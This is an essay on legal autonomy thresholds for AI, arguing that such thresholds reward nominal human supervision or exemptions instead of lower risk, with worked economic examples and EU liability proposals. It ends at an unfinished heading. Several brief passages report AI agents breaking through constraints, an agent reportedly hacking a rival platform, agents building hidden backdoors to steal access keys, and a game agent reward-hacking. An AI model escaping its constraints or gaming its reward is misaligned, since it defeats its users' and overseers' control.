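# Why legal thresholds based on autonomy may reward the wrong property in AI systems

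## What autonomy means in law, and how it differs from capability and risk

An autonomy threshold is a legal line at which duties, liability or rights change because a system counts as autonomous, which usually means that it acts without human intervention. Existing or proposed rules draw such lines for self-driving cars, weapons, automated decisions about individuals, and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by taking actions in software or in the world. Some proposals go further and would give a sufficiently autonomous system legal personhood, meaning it could hold rights and duties in its own name, as people and companies do.

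Critics of these thresholds object that most of the laws exist to prevent harm or to hold someone responsible for it, yet they classify systems by how independent of humans they are. Independence and danger are different properties. If they diverge often enough, the law will burden harmless systems, miss dangerous ones, and give developers a reason to adjust the human's role instead of reducing the danger.

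The strength of the complaint depends on what "autonomy" means, and writers on law and AI use the word in at least four senses.

### Four meanings of autonomy

In law, autonomy most often means operating without human intervention. The legal scholar Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, distinguishes it from automation. He treats cruise control as automated because the driver remains in active control, whereas an autonomous car makes decisions with no input from a driver. The European Union's AI Act also uses the word in this way, but requires very little independence. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system that needs a person to supply every input still has "some degree of independence of action", provided that no person controls or exactly specifies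 the output. Autonomy in the Act helps determine whether a product is an AI system, but does little to distinguish one AI system from another.

Elsewhere the concern is behaviour that a system's makers cannot predict. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of C-Path, a machine-learning program for cancer pathology. Pathologists had suspected that the tissue around a tumour might help with prognosis, but the program found that this tissue was a better guide to the course of breast cancer than the cancer cells, which went against prevailing medical opinion. Scherer points out that designers want such surprises, so they intend the unpredictability even when they do not intend the particular act. A court might treat what a learning system is exposed to after it leaves its designers as a superseding cause, an intervening event that relieves an earlier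 wrongdoer of liability. The victim could then have nobody to claim from, which is one form of what lawyers and philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Autonomy can also mean permission to act unaided. *ARC* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for robots, separates this permission from ability. In its examples, a robot able to administer medication does not thereby have authority to do so in a clinic, and a machine that runs unattended in a warehouse does not thereby have authority to do so in a care home, where the same machine is around different people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can also choose how independently an agent works without changing its abilities.

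The most demanding meaning is the ability to set one's own goals. This is closest to the word's origin, the Greek for "self" and "law", and to Kant's idea of a person who legislates the moral law for himself. Few of the systems that regulators deal with are autonomous in this sense. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, which the user grants to the agent. The passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, still picks the destination. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, measure autonomy on a scale that runs from a system that depends entirely on its principal to one that performs all tasks without oversight. They put the ability to generate one's own goals at the top of a separate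 scale, for goal complexity.

The different meanings of "autonomy" matter in court. A developer who pleads that "the AI acted autonomously" might mean that nobody was supervising it, which sounds like negligence, or that nobody could have foreseen what it did, which sounds like an excuse. If the developer means that the system had permission to act, the plea is close to an admission. It is clearer to use "autonomy" only for operation without human intervention and to call the other meanings unpredictability, permission and goal-setting.

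### Which of these is a lack of control

Controllability is how reliably a human can predict, correct or stop a system in practice. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity, including speed, to deal with whatever gets in the way. Their framework covers control in general, but it also applies well to a person supervising a machine, who is not in control if they cannot see a problem or cannot act on it in time. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) adds that operators need interfaces they can understand and the authority to make the final decision.

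A system can also be under one party's control but not another's. A passenger in a driverless taxi may be unable to correct it even though the company operating it can. Scherer similarly distinguishes a loss of local control, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, where nobody can.

Unpredictability directly reduces controllability, since prediction is part of the definition, but an unpredictable system can still be controlled. A pathologist, for example, can read C-Path's result and ignore it. Operation without a human is much weaker evidence that a system is hard to control. A passenger lift runs all day without an attendant, yet it is among the most controllable machines in a building because its movements are predictable and it has a stop button. The absence of a human matters when a system has to be corrected within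 seconds and nobody is in a position to do it.

Giving an AI system permission to act is not in itself a loss of control, because whoever gives permission can usually withdraw it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Part of this increase is to be expected, because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. The figures are evidence that users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience, but not that the new method catches as many errors.

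Whether a system that sets its own goals is the gravest case or a harmless one depends on whether a human can reset those goals. A system can also escape control without setting its own goals. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may break through constraints that hinder the goal its user gave it, and they cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

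### Capability, controllability and risk come apart

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone lets it do so unaided. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines it as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". Risk is a property of a particular use of a system, not of the system in the abstract.

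Car engineers have long treated controllability as one of several factors in risk. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, rates a hazard by its severity, by how often the situation arises, and by controllability, which it defines as the avoidance of harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". A fault that no driver could correct may still be a small risk if it is rare or does little damage. This definition of controllability fits badly when there is no driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the driver's reaction with the vehicle's own ability to fall back to a safe state and the ability of people outside the vehicle to anticipate what it will do. This is a sensible engineering measure, but it moves part of the control from a person to the machine.

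Autonomy, capability and risk can diverge widely. A robot vacuum cleaner works alone for an hour but is capable of very little. A frontier language model that answers one question at a time is highly capable and closely directed, yet a single answer could do great harm if it went to someone building a weapon. In *Mind The Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) criticize the G7's guiding principles for overlooking these differences. They argue that by targeting the "most advanced" models, the principles cover a state-of-the-art model that only writes text rather than an older, smaller model that runs in a loop and can alter a database. They also object to treating autonomy as a scale, because they see the real change as structural, from a single output to a repeating cycle of reasoning and action. This is less convincing, because a person may approve every action in that cycle, some of them or none,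 and those are differences of degree.

An automatic safety brake even lowers risk by acting without the human. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the official investigation, which Chesterman recounts, the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior". The car was travelling at 40 miles per hour, so it was still about 23 metres away, far enough to lose much of its speed by braking hard. With the brake enabled, the car would have been more autonomous and very probably less dangerous.

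For AI agents there are now some numbers. Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million individual actions by agents, from 1 to 10, for autonomy and for risk, and then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Some of the groups at the extremes were these:

| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a computer system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
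| Building hidden backdoors to steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

An autonomy threshold at 5 would cover the health check but not the chemicals. The scores have weaknesses, however. Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulated, and it believes that many of the apparent thefts were tests. The groups come from the extremes, so they show that autonomy and risk can diverge, but not how often they do. The risk score mostly measures how bad the outcome would be if something went wrong, so if the absence of a human makes errors more likely or lets them run longer, the score will largely fail to reflect it.

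That last point is the main argument for using autonomy as a test of risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, holds that two equally capable systems can pose very different risks depending on how autonomously they act, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of any malfunction or misuse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly argue that more autonomy always means less frequent or weaker oversight. With capability and setting held constant, autonomy does seem to increase risk in most systems, though the safety brake is an exception because the human it replaces is too slow. But autonomy adds little risk where a malfunction or misuse would have only minor consequences. Both works treat autonomy as one dimension among several, and the MAIAM proposal scores capability and the stakes of the domain separately.

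### Three reasons why autonomy troubles the law

So far the purpose of the law has been to prevent harm, and some laws have other purposes. Chesterman separates three.

Driverless cars are a risk-management problem. The aim is to reduce deaths and make clear who pays when there is harm. Almost nobody objects in principle to a machine driving if it drives better than a person. Autonomy matters here only because it affects harm and liability.

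Some commentators argue that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war more faithfully than soldiers do, since many war crimes come from fatigue, fear or anger. Many people would still object to a machine that decides to kill, because they think delegating that decision is morally wrong, however good the machine's safety record.

Decisions by public authorities raise a problem of legitimacy. In Chesterman's example, a private company may hire a man because his name is Jared, but his name should not affect his claim to government benefits. Public authorities owe citizens a proper process as well as an efficient result. Sometimes the process includes a person. In 2018 an English tax tribunal held that a statute's wording required a notice to come from "a real 'flesh and blood' officer" and not from a computer.

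When people object to the absence of a human, the law can reasonably use that absence as its test. Autonomy is therefore a reasonable test for moral limits and for at least some questions of legitimacy, even if it is a poor test of risk. But weapons can also malfunction and benefits algorithms can make mistakes, so one statute may use autonomy well for one purpose and badly for another. Chesterman doubts that requiring a human step would protect people much in routine decisions, because those who approve computer-prompted outcomes all day soon do little more than rubber-stamp them.

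### Why lawmakers like the line

A legal threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. With the blood-alcohol limit, for example, police measure alcohol at the roadside because they cannot measure danger directly. Alcohol tracks danger closely enough for the limit to be useful, although some drivers above it would have got home safely. A threshold can therefore use a proxy for harm, provided the proxy is easy to check and tracks the harm tolerably well.

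Human presence is easy to check. An inspector can see whether someone is in the driver's seat or whether a named official signed a letter. Measuring capability requires tests, and experts disagree on what to test for. *The Loss of Control Playbook* compares how two companies define the point at which an AI system's ability to do AI research becomes a concern. Anthropic refers to full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, while Google DeepMind refers to a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Assessing risk requires estimating how likely an accident is before it has happened.

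Lawmakers also have an older reason to use autonomy as a threshold, which is that much existing law takes a responsible person for granted. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic provides that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", and some jurisdictions define a ship as a manned vessel. Regulation generally, as Reed and colleagues describe it, assumes that the people in charge of an activity know its risks and can control them, and so can fairly answer for what goes wrong. An autonomy threshold marks where that assumption stops being safe. The old rules can stay in place below the threshold, and a legislature has to decide who answers in the driver's place only above it. This saves legislatures work that a threshold based on capability or risk would not, since a system's capability or risk doesn't indicate whether a responsible person is still there.

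An inspector can only see whether a person is present, however, and a person's presence does not make a system controllable. The Uber car that crashed in Tempe had a safety driver at the wheel to intervene if necessary. The system could not alert her, and police concluded that she had most likely been watching a television show for the twenty minutes before the crash.

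## How a legal threshold changes what developers build

An inspector who checked only for a driver would have passed the Uber car in Tempe. A firm that knows what inspectors check can design its system to pass. Whether it does depends largely on how much it would save.

Suppose a firm sells software that sets drug doses for hospital patients, and it can build the product in three ways. In design A, pharmacists review every dose and have the time, information and authority to catch and correct mistakes. In design B, one pharmacist approves several hundred doses an hour, too fast to check most of them carefully. This is nominal supervision, a human role that satisfies the law but gives the person little chance to notice or correct errors. In design C, doses go to the ward without any pharmacist seeing them.

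### From a line to an incentive

Suppose a legislature requires a $5 million safety audit every year for any dosing system that operates without human approval. This threshold distorts the firm's choice of design only if three conditions hold.

The incentive depends on the cost changing sharply at the legal threshold. Here the firm owes either $5 million or nothing, so a small change that moves the product across the threshold saves the full $5 million.

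Changing the property that the law uses must also cost the firm less than the change would save. Whether a system operates without human intervention is often cheap to change. Osmond and Jego describe an agent's autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the text a model produces and the software command that carries it out. A programmer can add a confirmation step in an afternoon, but a person with the time and knowledge to use it well is expensive. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the user's role as a design decision, and notes that developers in high-stakes fields often choose low autonomy because checkpoints and review steps satisfy requirements for accountability and auditing. That is a good reason to add a checkpoint, provided someone actually reviews what the system proposes.

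The last condition is that the regulator can observe only that property. If inspectors could count the wrong doses that the pharmacist in design B lets through, the firm would gain nothing from B. But they see only a name and a time beside each approval, and these look much the same in A and B.

### Relabelling, redesigning and restricting

A firm can respond to such a line by relabelling its system, redesigning it or restricting its use.

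Relabelling changes only how a product is described. The dosing firm might call its outputs "recommendations" even though the hospital's pumps carry them out automatically. Critics suspect carmakers of doing something similar when they classify their systems as Level 2, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, warns that firms may also split a system into modules that each fall below a threshold, without materially reducing the harm. Paz argues this without data on how often it happens. The warning concerns rules based on risk, so dropping autonomy as the test would not by itself solve the problem.

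Developers may respond to a threshold by redesigning the product. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for exporting advanced AI chips to China. As the Institute for Law & AI recounts in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Nvidia then modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, in China. A year later the department extended the controls to those versions. But redesign may be what the lawmaker hoped for. If the dosing firm moves from C to A, the audit requirement has worked even though nobody carries out an audit.

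A firm that restricts use still sells the product, but not for the uses or in the places that the rule covers. The dosing firm could sell design C only for vitamins, or only abroad. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes two legal limits of this kind. India's road traffic law requires a driver in effective control, which legal commentators read as ruling out fully driverless cars. In accounting, AI can draft the figures, but only a chartered accountant can certify a company's financial statements. The law reserves that task for a human so that someone is accountable for a wrong certification, whether or not AI could do the work.

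### What the firm builds

The table shows the firm's yearly profit from each design, in millions of dollars, and the number of patients the firm expects the design to injure in a year. The last three columns show profit under different rules.

| Design | Injuries | Profit, no rule | Profit, $5m audit for unsupervised systems | Profit, $0.3m charge per injury | Profit, same charge but C exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
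| A: effective supervision | 10 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| B: nominal supervision | 40 | 10 | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| C: no supervisor | 30 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 12 |

With no rule, the firm builds C, which earns the most. The audit requirement cuts C's profit to 7, so the firm switches to B and injuries rise from 30 to 40. An audit might have made C safer, but the firm no longer sells C, so no patient benefits.

A charge of $0.3 million per injury, whichever design caused it, makes A the most profitable design. The firm pays $3 million on A, $12 million on B and $9 million on C. The regulator doesn't need to know anything about the pharmacists. But if a court or legislature exempts C from the charge because the system acted autonomously, C earns $12 million again and the firm chooses it again.

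Both failures are perverse incentives, meaning that a rule rewards conduct that defeats its purpose. Duties that rise with autonomy encourage firms to add nominal human supervision, because it costs less than meeting the duties. Firms have the opposite incentive, to give up control, when liability falls with autonomy, because they stop paying for harm once no human is in charge.

The exemption can even lead a firm to build a design it would reject without the rules. Suppose removing the pharmacists annoyed customers so much that C earned only 6 before any charge. Without the rules, no firm would choose C over A or B. With a charge on A and B and an exemption for C, the firm would choose C, since 6 is more than the 5 it could earn from A.

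The law could have this effect without explicitly exempting autonomous systems. Making the AI system a legal person could do it, if the system were liable for the harm in place of its maker. Ordinary fault-based liability may have a weaker form of the same effect. As Reed and colleagues point out, people are not absolutely responsible for what their agents do or for machines that fail. Their responsibility depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took, so a firm may owe less for a system whose errors nobody could have predicted. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. In the example, that principle would rule out the exemption for C.

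### When the threshold would work

The audit requirement fails in the example partly because of the numbers, and other numbers would give other results.

The most important assumption is that B injures 40 patients. If it injured 20, switching from C to B would reduce injuries from 30 to 20. The threshold would then be useful, though not the best rule, because A would still be safer. So the case against the threshold is much stronger if a half-attentive human can be worse than no human at all, which is not obvious.

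Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, show how it could happen. In their economic model, a manufacturer chooses how many situations its system can handle alone, and users pay less attention the less often they have to step in. Their numerical illustration gives these expected harms:

- Without AI, the human handles every situation and the expected harm is 10.
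- With a low-autonomy system, the human handles 60% of situations but causes an expected harm of 20 each time, or 12 overall.
- With a high-autonomy system, the human handles only 20% of situations at an expected harm of 30 each time, or 6 overall.

The low-autonomy system is the most harmful of the three, much as B is in the dosing example. If users bear the cost of the harm, the manufacturer earns 11 from low autonomy and 7 from high autonomy, so it chooses low autonomy. If the manufacturer bears the cost, the figures become −1 and 1, and it chooses high autonomy. Liability for harm therefore leads this manufacturer to make the system more autonomous and safer, while an extra duty on high autonomy would discourage the safer design. Liability can also have a drawback in the model, because the manufacturer may respond by raising its price, so that fewer people buy the product, or by not developing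 it. The figures are illustrative, and the result depends on the assumption that the system outperforms its users.

A firm may also take less care when someone else has a duty to catch its errors. The dosing firm might build automatic dose limits into C but leave them out of B because it expects the pharmacist to notice a dangerous dose. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a similar effect in a model where one company creates a general-purpose AI system and others adapt it to particular uses. If the regulator sets a weak safety standard for the adapters alone, the creator can invest very little in safety, because the adapters must make up the difference. In one numerical example, final safety fell in two of three fields of use. Setting standards for both kinds of company avoided the fall. The standard in the model applies directly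 to safety rather than autonomy, so the parallel extends only to the firm's reliance on someone else's duty.

The example also assumes that inspectors cannot distinguish A from B. If they could, and the audit requirement also covered nominal supervision, A would earn 8, B would earn 5 and C would earn 7, so the firm would choose effective supervision. A threshold based on whether supervision works, instead of whether a supervisor exists, would therefore lead the firm to supervise effectively, but inspections would be harder.

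The firm's choice also depends on the size of the duty. If the audit cost less than $2 million, the firm would still choose C, because C earns $2 million more than B before audit costs.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the audit requirement is the only law. Most firms already face some liability for the injuries they cause. If that liability were $0.1 million per injury, A would earn 7, B 6 and C 9, so the firm would still build C. Adding the audit requirement would reduce C to 4, and because liability already keeps B below A, the firm would build A. A defender of autonomy thresholds can fairly say that critics should judge them together with the rest of the law.

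That defence requires the firm to pay for the injuries B causes, and a nominal supervisor may be one way to avoid paying. Tschider, in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, suggests that humans in the loop may serve as liability shields. If the pharmacist who clicked "approve" were held liable for every injury, B would earn its full 10 and the firm would build it, even with a charge of $0.3 million per injury on the other designs. Moving liability to a system's operators can help only if it leads them to supervise the system better, a result that De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) derive from a theoretical model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*.

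The charge on harm works only if someone traces each injury to the software and the amount is roughly right. The firm chooses design A if the charge is between $0.2 million and $0.8 million. Below that range it stays with C, and above it no design makes a profit.

### Evidence from the weight of Japanese cars

All of this is theory so far. The best measurements of how firms respond to a legal threshold come from a different industry. Japan sets fuel-economy targets that get easier in steps as a car's weight increases. Under the rules in force until 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre just below 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 just above it. A carmaker with a model slightly under 1,520 kilograms could get an easier target by adding weight, even though extra weight makes a car burn more fuel.

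In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) examined the new vehicles on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 configurations a year. If carmakers had ignored the weight thresholds, the number of models should have varied smoothly with weight. Ito and Sallee fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the thresholds and treated any surplus at a threshold as models that carmakers had made heavier. At 1,520 kilograms they found 285 more models than expected, nearly four times the number the curve predicted.

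The government introduced a new schedule with different lines in 2009, and the clusters moved to the new lines. A cluster at one weight could have another cause, such as a popular engine size, but it is hard to explain the move by anything other than the rule.

Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars are more dangerous to people outside them, and a rough calculation puts the cost of this added danger at $1 billion a year. This equals about 103 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

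A subsidy that began in 2009 allowed a further test, because it went to individual models that beat their weight-based target. Ito and Sallee could therefore match 675 models from before and after the change. Most of the ordinary cars that gained the subsidy became both more fuel-efficient and heavier. The target hardly varied with weight for very small cars, and most of those that qualified became more fuel-efficient and slightly lighter. Their makers may have had other reasons to keep them light, but we would expect this difference if the slope of the target caused the added weight.

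The study is less damning about proxies than these figures suggest, because the distorted weight-based rule was still much better than a crude rule without the distortion. Ito and Sallee simulated three policies that would all save the same amount of fuel. The weight-based rule cost $1,843 per car, and nearly 30% of that came from the pointless added weight. A single target for all cars cost $3,590, because it required enormous changes to some models and none to others. A single target with tradable credits, which let carmakers who beat the target sell their surplus to those who missed it, cost only $731. The weight-based rule cost about two and a half times as much as this best alternative, though *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) gives the ratio as two in the published version.

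The general mechanism surely carries over to AI. Firms changed an attribute that the rule used, by the amount that the rule rewarded, even though the change worked against the rule's purpose and the attribute, a car's weight, was costly to alter. In Ito and Sallee's model, the distortion grows as the attribute becomes more responsive to incentives, and a regulator should rely on that attribute less. Adding a confirmation step to software is probably easier than adding 110 kilograms to a car, which suggests that autonomy would respond at least as strongly.

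The car case also differs from AI in important ways. The cars actually became heavier, so the study provides evidence of redesign but little about relabelling or supervision that exists only on paper. The size of the effect does not carry over to AI either, because it depends on the Japanese schedule and on the cost of altering a car. And regulators could measure fuel economy directly, whereas they often cannot observe how dangerous an AI system is. Ito and Sallee acknowledge that a secondary attribute may belong in a good rule when regulators cannot target the harm itself and the attribute is correlated with it, which is usually the case for an autonomy threshold.

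Firms also don't always change the attribute that a threshold measures. Ito and Sallee cite research in which American livestock farms reduced their size to stay under a regulatory threshold. They also cite a study of the Clean Air Act, which exempts sufficiently small firms. The study found that firms moved to counties where the restrictions did not apply, but found no evidence that they manipulated their size. Firms seem to look for the cheapest way to avoid a rule, and lawmakers may not predict it correctly.

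### When a rule's wording parts from its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* places such failures in a wider class. The name comes from technical AI safety, where misspecification means that a system behaves differently from what its designers intended, often because they rewarded a convenient substitute for their goal. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. The paper, from the Institute for Law & AI, applies the idea to legislation. A rule's text uses a proxy for the rule's purpose, meaning a term or measurement that is easier to apply. Governance misspecification occurs when the rule, as courts and officials interpret and enforce it, fails to achieve its purpose because the proxy is a poor substitute for it.

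A rule is overinclusive if it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and underinclusive if it misses conduct that it should cover. The audit requirement in the dosing example is underinclusive because it misses design B. A 2011 Nevada law, the first in the United States to regulate driverless cars, was overinclusive. It defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself "without the active intervention of a human operator". Commentators soon noticed that this technically included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, a safety feature that briefly takes control from the driver. The legislature had to repeal the law and enact a more detailed definition.

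The drafters of the Nevada law chose too broad a definition, which they could fix by writing a better one. Nobody was gaming the law. In other cases, the problem is that the technology changes. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government repeatedly raised the limit, which reached 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then buyers could also link many unrestricted machines into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers, yet this kind of limit stayed in force until 2006.

 

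Deliberate adaptation is harder to fix, because firms will study the new wording as closely as the old. The Institute for Law & AI recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text so that courts can interpret the proxy accordingly, regularly reviewing whether the rule still works, and updating it quickly. After Nvidia's redesign, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The Commerce Department could act quickly partly because it waived the usual 30-day wait before a new rule takes effect. A legislature will usually be slower to change an autonomy threshold written into a statute. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on updates. It argues that replacing each AI benchmark or evaluation after developers have learned to game it treats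 every failure as a local technical problem and leaves governance always trying to catch up.

Lawmakers can still use proxies. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* itself defends the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which, like the blood-alcohol limit, is imperfect but easy to enforce. But a speed limit reduces harm even when drivers obey it only to avoid a fine, because a slower car hits a pedestrian with less force. Many autonomy thresholds lack this advantage, since a firm that adds a pharmacist only to avoid an audit may not prevent any wrong doses.

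## Legal personhood and the defence that the AI acted on its own

The dosing firm went back to its unsupervised design once the law exempted that design from the charge for injuries. Few lawmakers would write such a blunt exemption, but two other changes could have the same effect. A legislature could make the AI system a legal person that owes compensation itself and pays from its own assets or insurance. Or a court could accept the defence that the system acted autonomously, so nobody could have foreseen the harm and nobody was at fault.

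### What an injured person has to prove

Many claims for accidental injury rest on negligence. In California the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill on AI and liability, applies these requirements to an invented company, XYZ Corp. To save money, XYZ skips some recommended safety checks on its navigation software for driverless cars and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian.

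XYZ owed the public a duty to make its product reasonably safe. It breached that duty by failing to test for something as ordinary as roadworks. The breach was an actual cause of the injury because the crash would not have happened without the defective software. It was also a proximate cause, meaning one linked closely enough to the injury for the law to count it, because failing to test for road closures could foreseeably lead to a crash at one.

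XYZ might reply that nobody told the car to accelerate and nobody could have predicted that it would. This hardly affects the duty, but it may weaken the claim of breach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that a defendant breaches the duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, and that a company can't take precautions against something it has no reason to expect. A court may also find the chain of causation broken if it treats the AI's behaviour as an independent cause. Wrongs that require intention, such as fraud, are harder still to prove, since a machine may have produced the false statement without any person intending it.

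XYZ's defence depends largely on how precisely it had to foresee the accident. If it had to foresee this acceleration at this closure, unpredictability would excuse nearly every failure of a learning system. Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and XYZ loses on that test. A developer that stresses how unpredictable its system is may even help the plaintiff, because it is foreseeably dangerous to release such a system where unexpected behaviour can injure someone.

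The defence is strongest when a developer has tested its system thoroughly and the system then causes a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. Negligence law deliberately excuses a developer that took reasonable care, but this leaves the victim uncompensated. The result is a responsibility gap, though a much narrower one than the phrase "the AI acted autonomously" suggests.

### The European Parliament's electronic persons

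The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) took a wider view of the gap. This resolution asked the European Commission to propose legislation but had no legal force itself. The Parliament called a robot autonomous to the extent that it can decide what to do and then do it without outside control or influence. This definition requires more than operation without human intervention, since a robot can work unattended while its maker's instructions still determine what it does. The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the less they are simple tools in someone's hands. It argued that once robots learn from their own experience and behave unforeseeably, the traditional rules would no longer identify who should pay.

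The Parliament asked the Commission to study six possible solutions. The best known was to eventually create a legal status for robots, under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The others concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a register linking each robot to its fund. One of these would have let manufacturers, programmers, owners and users limit their liability if they paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance.

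By contrast, another paragraph of the same resolution provides that once the people ultimately responsible are known, their liability should be proportional to how much instruction they gave the robot and how autonomous it is. The greater the robot's autonomy or ability to learn, and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be.

Suppose a robot causes €1 million of damage (the figures here are invented). Its trainer might owe €300,000 if the robot mostly follows instructions and €800,000 if it has learned most of its behaviour. If a slightly more autonomous robot counted as an electronic person and paid in the trainer's place, the trainer would owe nothing. A trainer whose robot was just below that threshold could therefore save €800,000 per accident by making it slightly more autonomous.

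The Parliament did not propose quite this combination. It offered electronic personhood only as a long-term option, and it stated that for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". It also left open whether the robot's liability would replace the maker's, which the incentive depends on.

The rule for trainers is also flawed, because if responsibility grows with the length of training, a firm that trains its robot for an extra year to make it safer takes on a larger share of the liability. The Parliament probably wanted to attribute behaviour to the person who shaped it, since it also warned against confusing skills a robot gets from training with those it learns on its own. But that distinction gives trainers a reason to argue that the robot learned its harmful behaviour without them.

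In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). More than 150 experts in fields including robotics, law and medicine had signed it (Euronews, 2018), and UP' Magazine later counted 220 signatories. They called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Their factual complaint was that the Parliament had only a superficial understanding of how unpredictable robots were and how far they could teach themselves (The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*). This argument was stronger in 2018 than it is now, because AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks and sometimes break through their constraints.

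The signatories' legal argument has held up better. A company can be a legal person because human beings represent and direct it. If people do the same for a robot, the law can hold them responsible directly, and if no one does, the comparison with a company fails.

### Strict liability for autonomous systems

In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution rejected legal personality for AI systems as unnecessary, on the ground that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. It proposed to make the operator liable, as the law often does with the owner of a car, because the operator controls the risk and benefits from it.

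The proposal still used autonomy to decide how strict the liability should be. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. A system was high-risk if it had a significant potential, when operating autonomously, to cause harm at random and beyond what people could reasonably expect. The Commission would review an official list of all high-risk types at least every six months. Operators of other systems would be liable only for fault, but they would have to prove they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and kept it updated.

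This threshold would be harder to manipulate than one based on whether a human is present. The proposal called a system autonomous if it interpreted its input and was not limited to predetermined instructions, even though its developer's choices constrained it. Having a pharmacist sign off each dose would not change that. A firm could still argue that human approval lowered the "degree of autonomy of decision-making", a factor in the risk assessment, to try to keep its type of system off the list. It would gain less than under many thresholds, because the operator would bear the burden of proof even for unlisted systems.

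For both categories of system, the proposal barred operators from escaping liability by arguing that their system's autonomous activity caused the harm. The Parliament had foreseen that an operator might claim that such activity put the event outside its control.

The larger weakness was a cap on compensation. An operator would pay at most €2 million for deaths and injuries from a single operation of a high-risk system, however many people it harmed. If a driverless bus on the list killed twenty passengers, their families would share the €2 million, or €100,000 each. Victims could still bring other claims, such as one against the manufacturer of a defective product. Under this regime, though, an operator would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the cap.

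### When the liable party cannot pay

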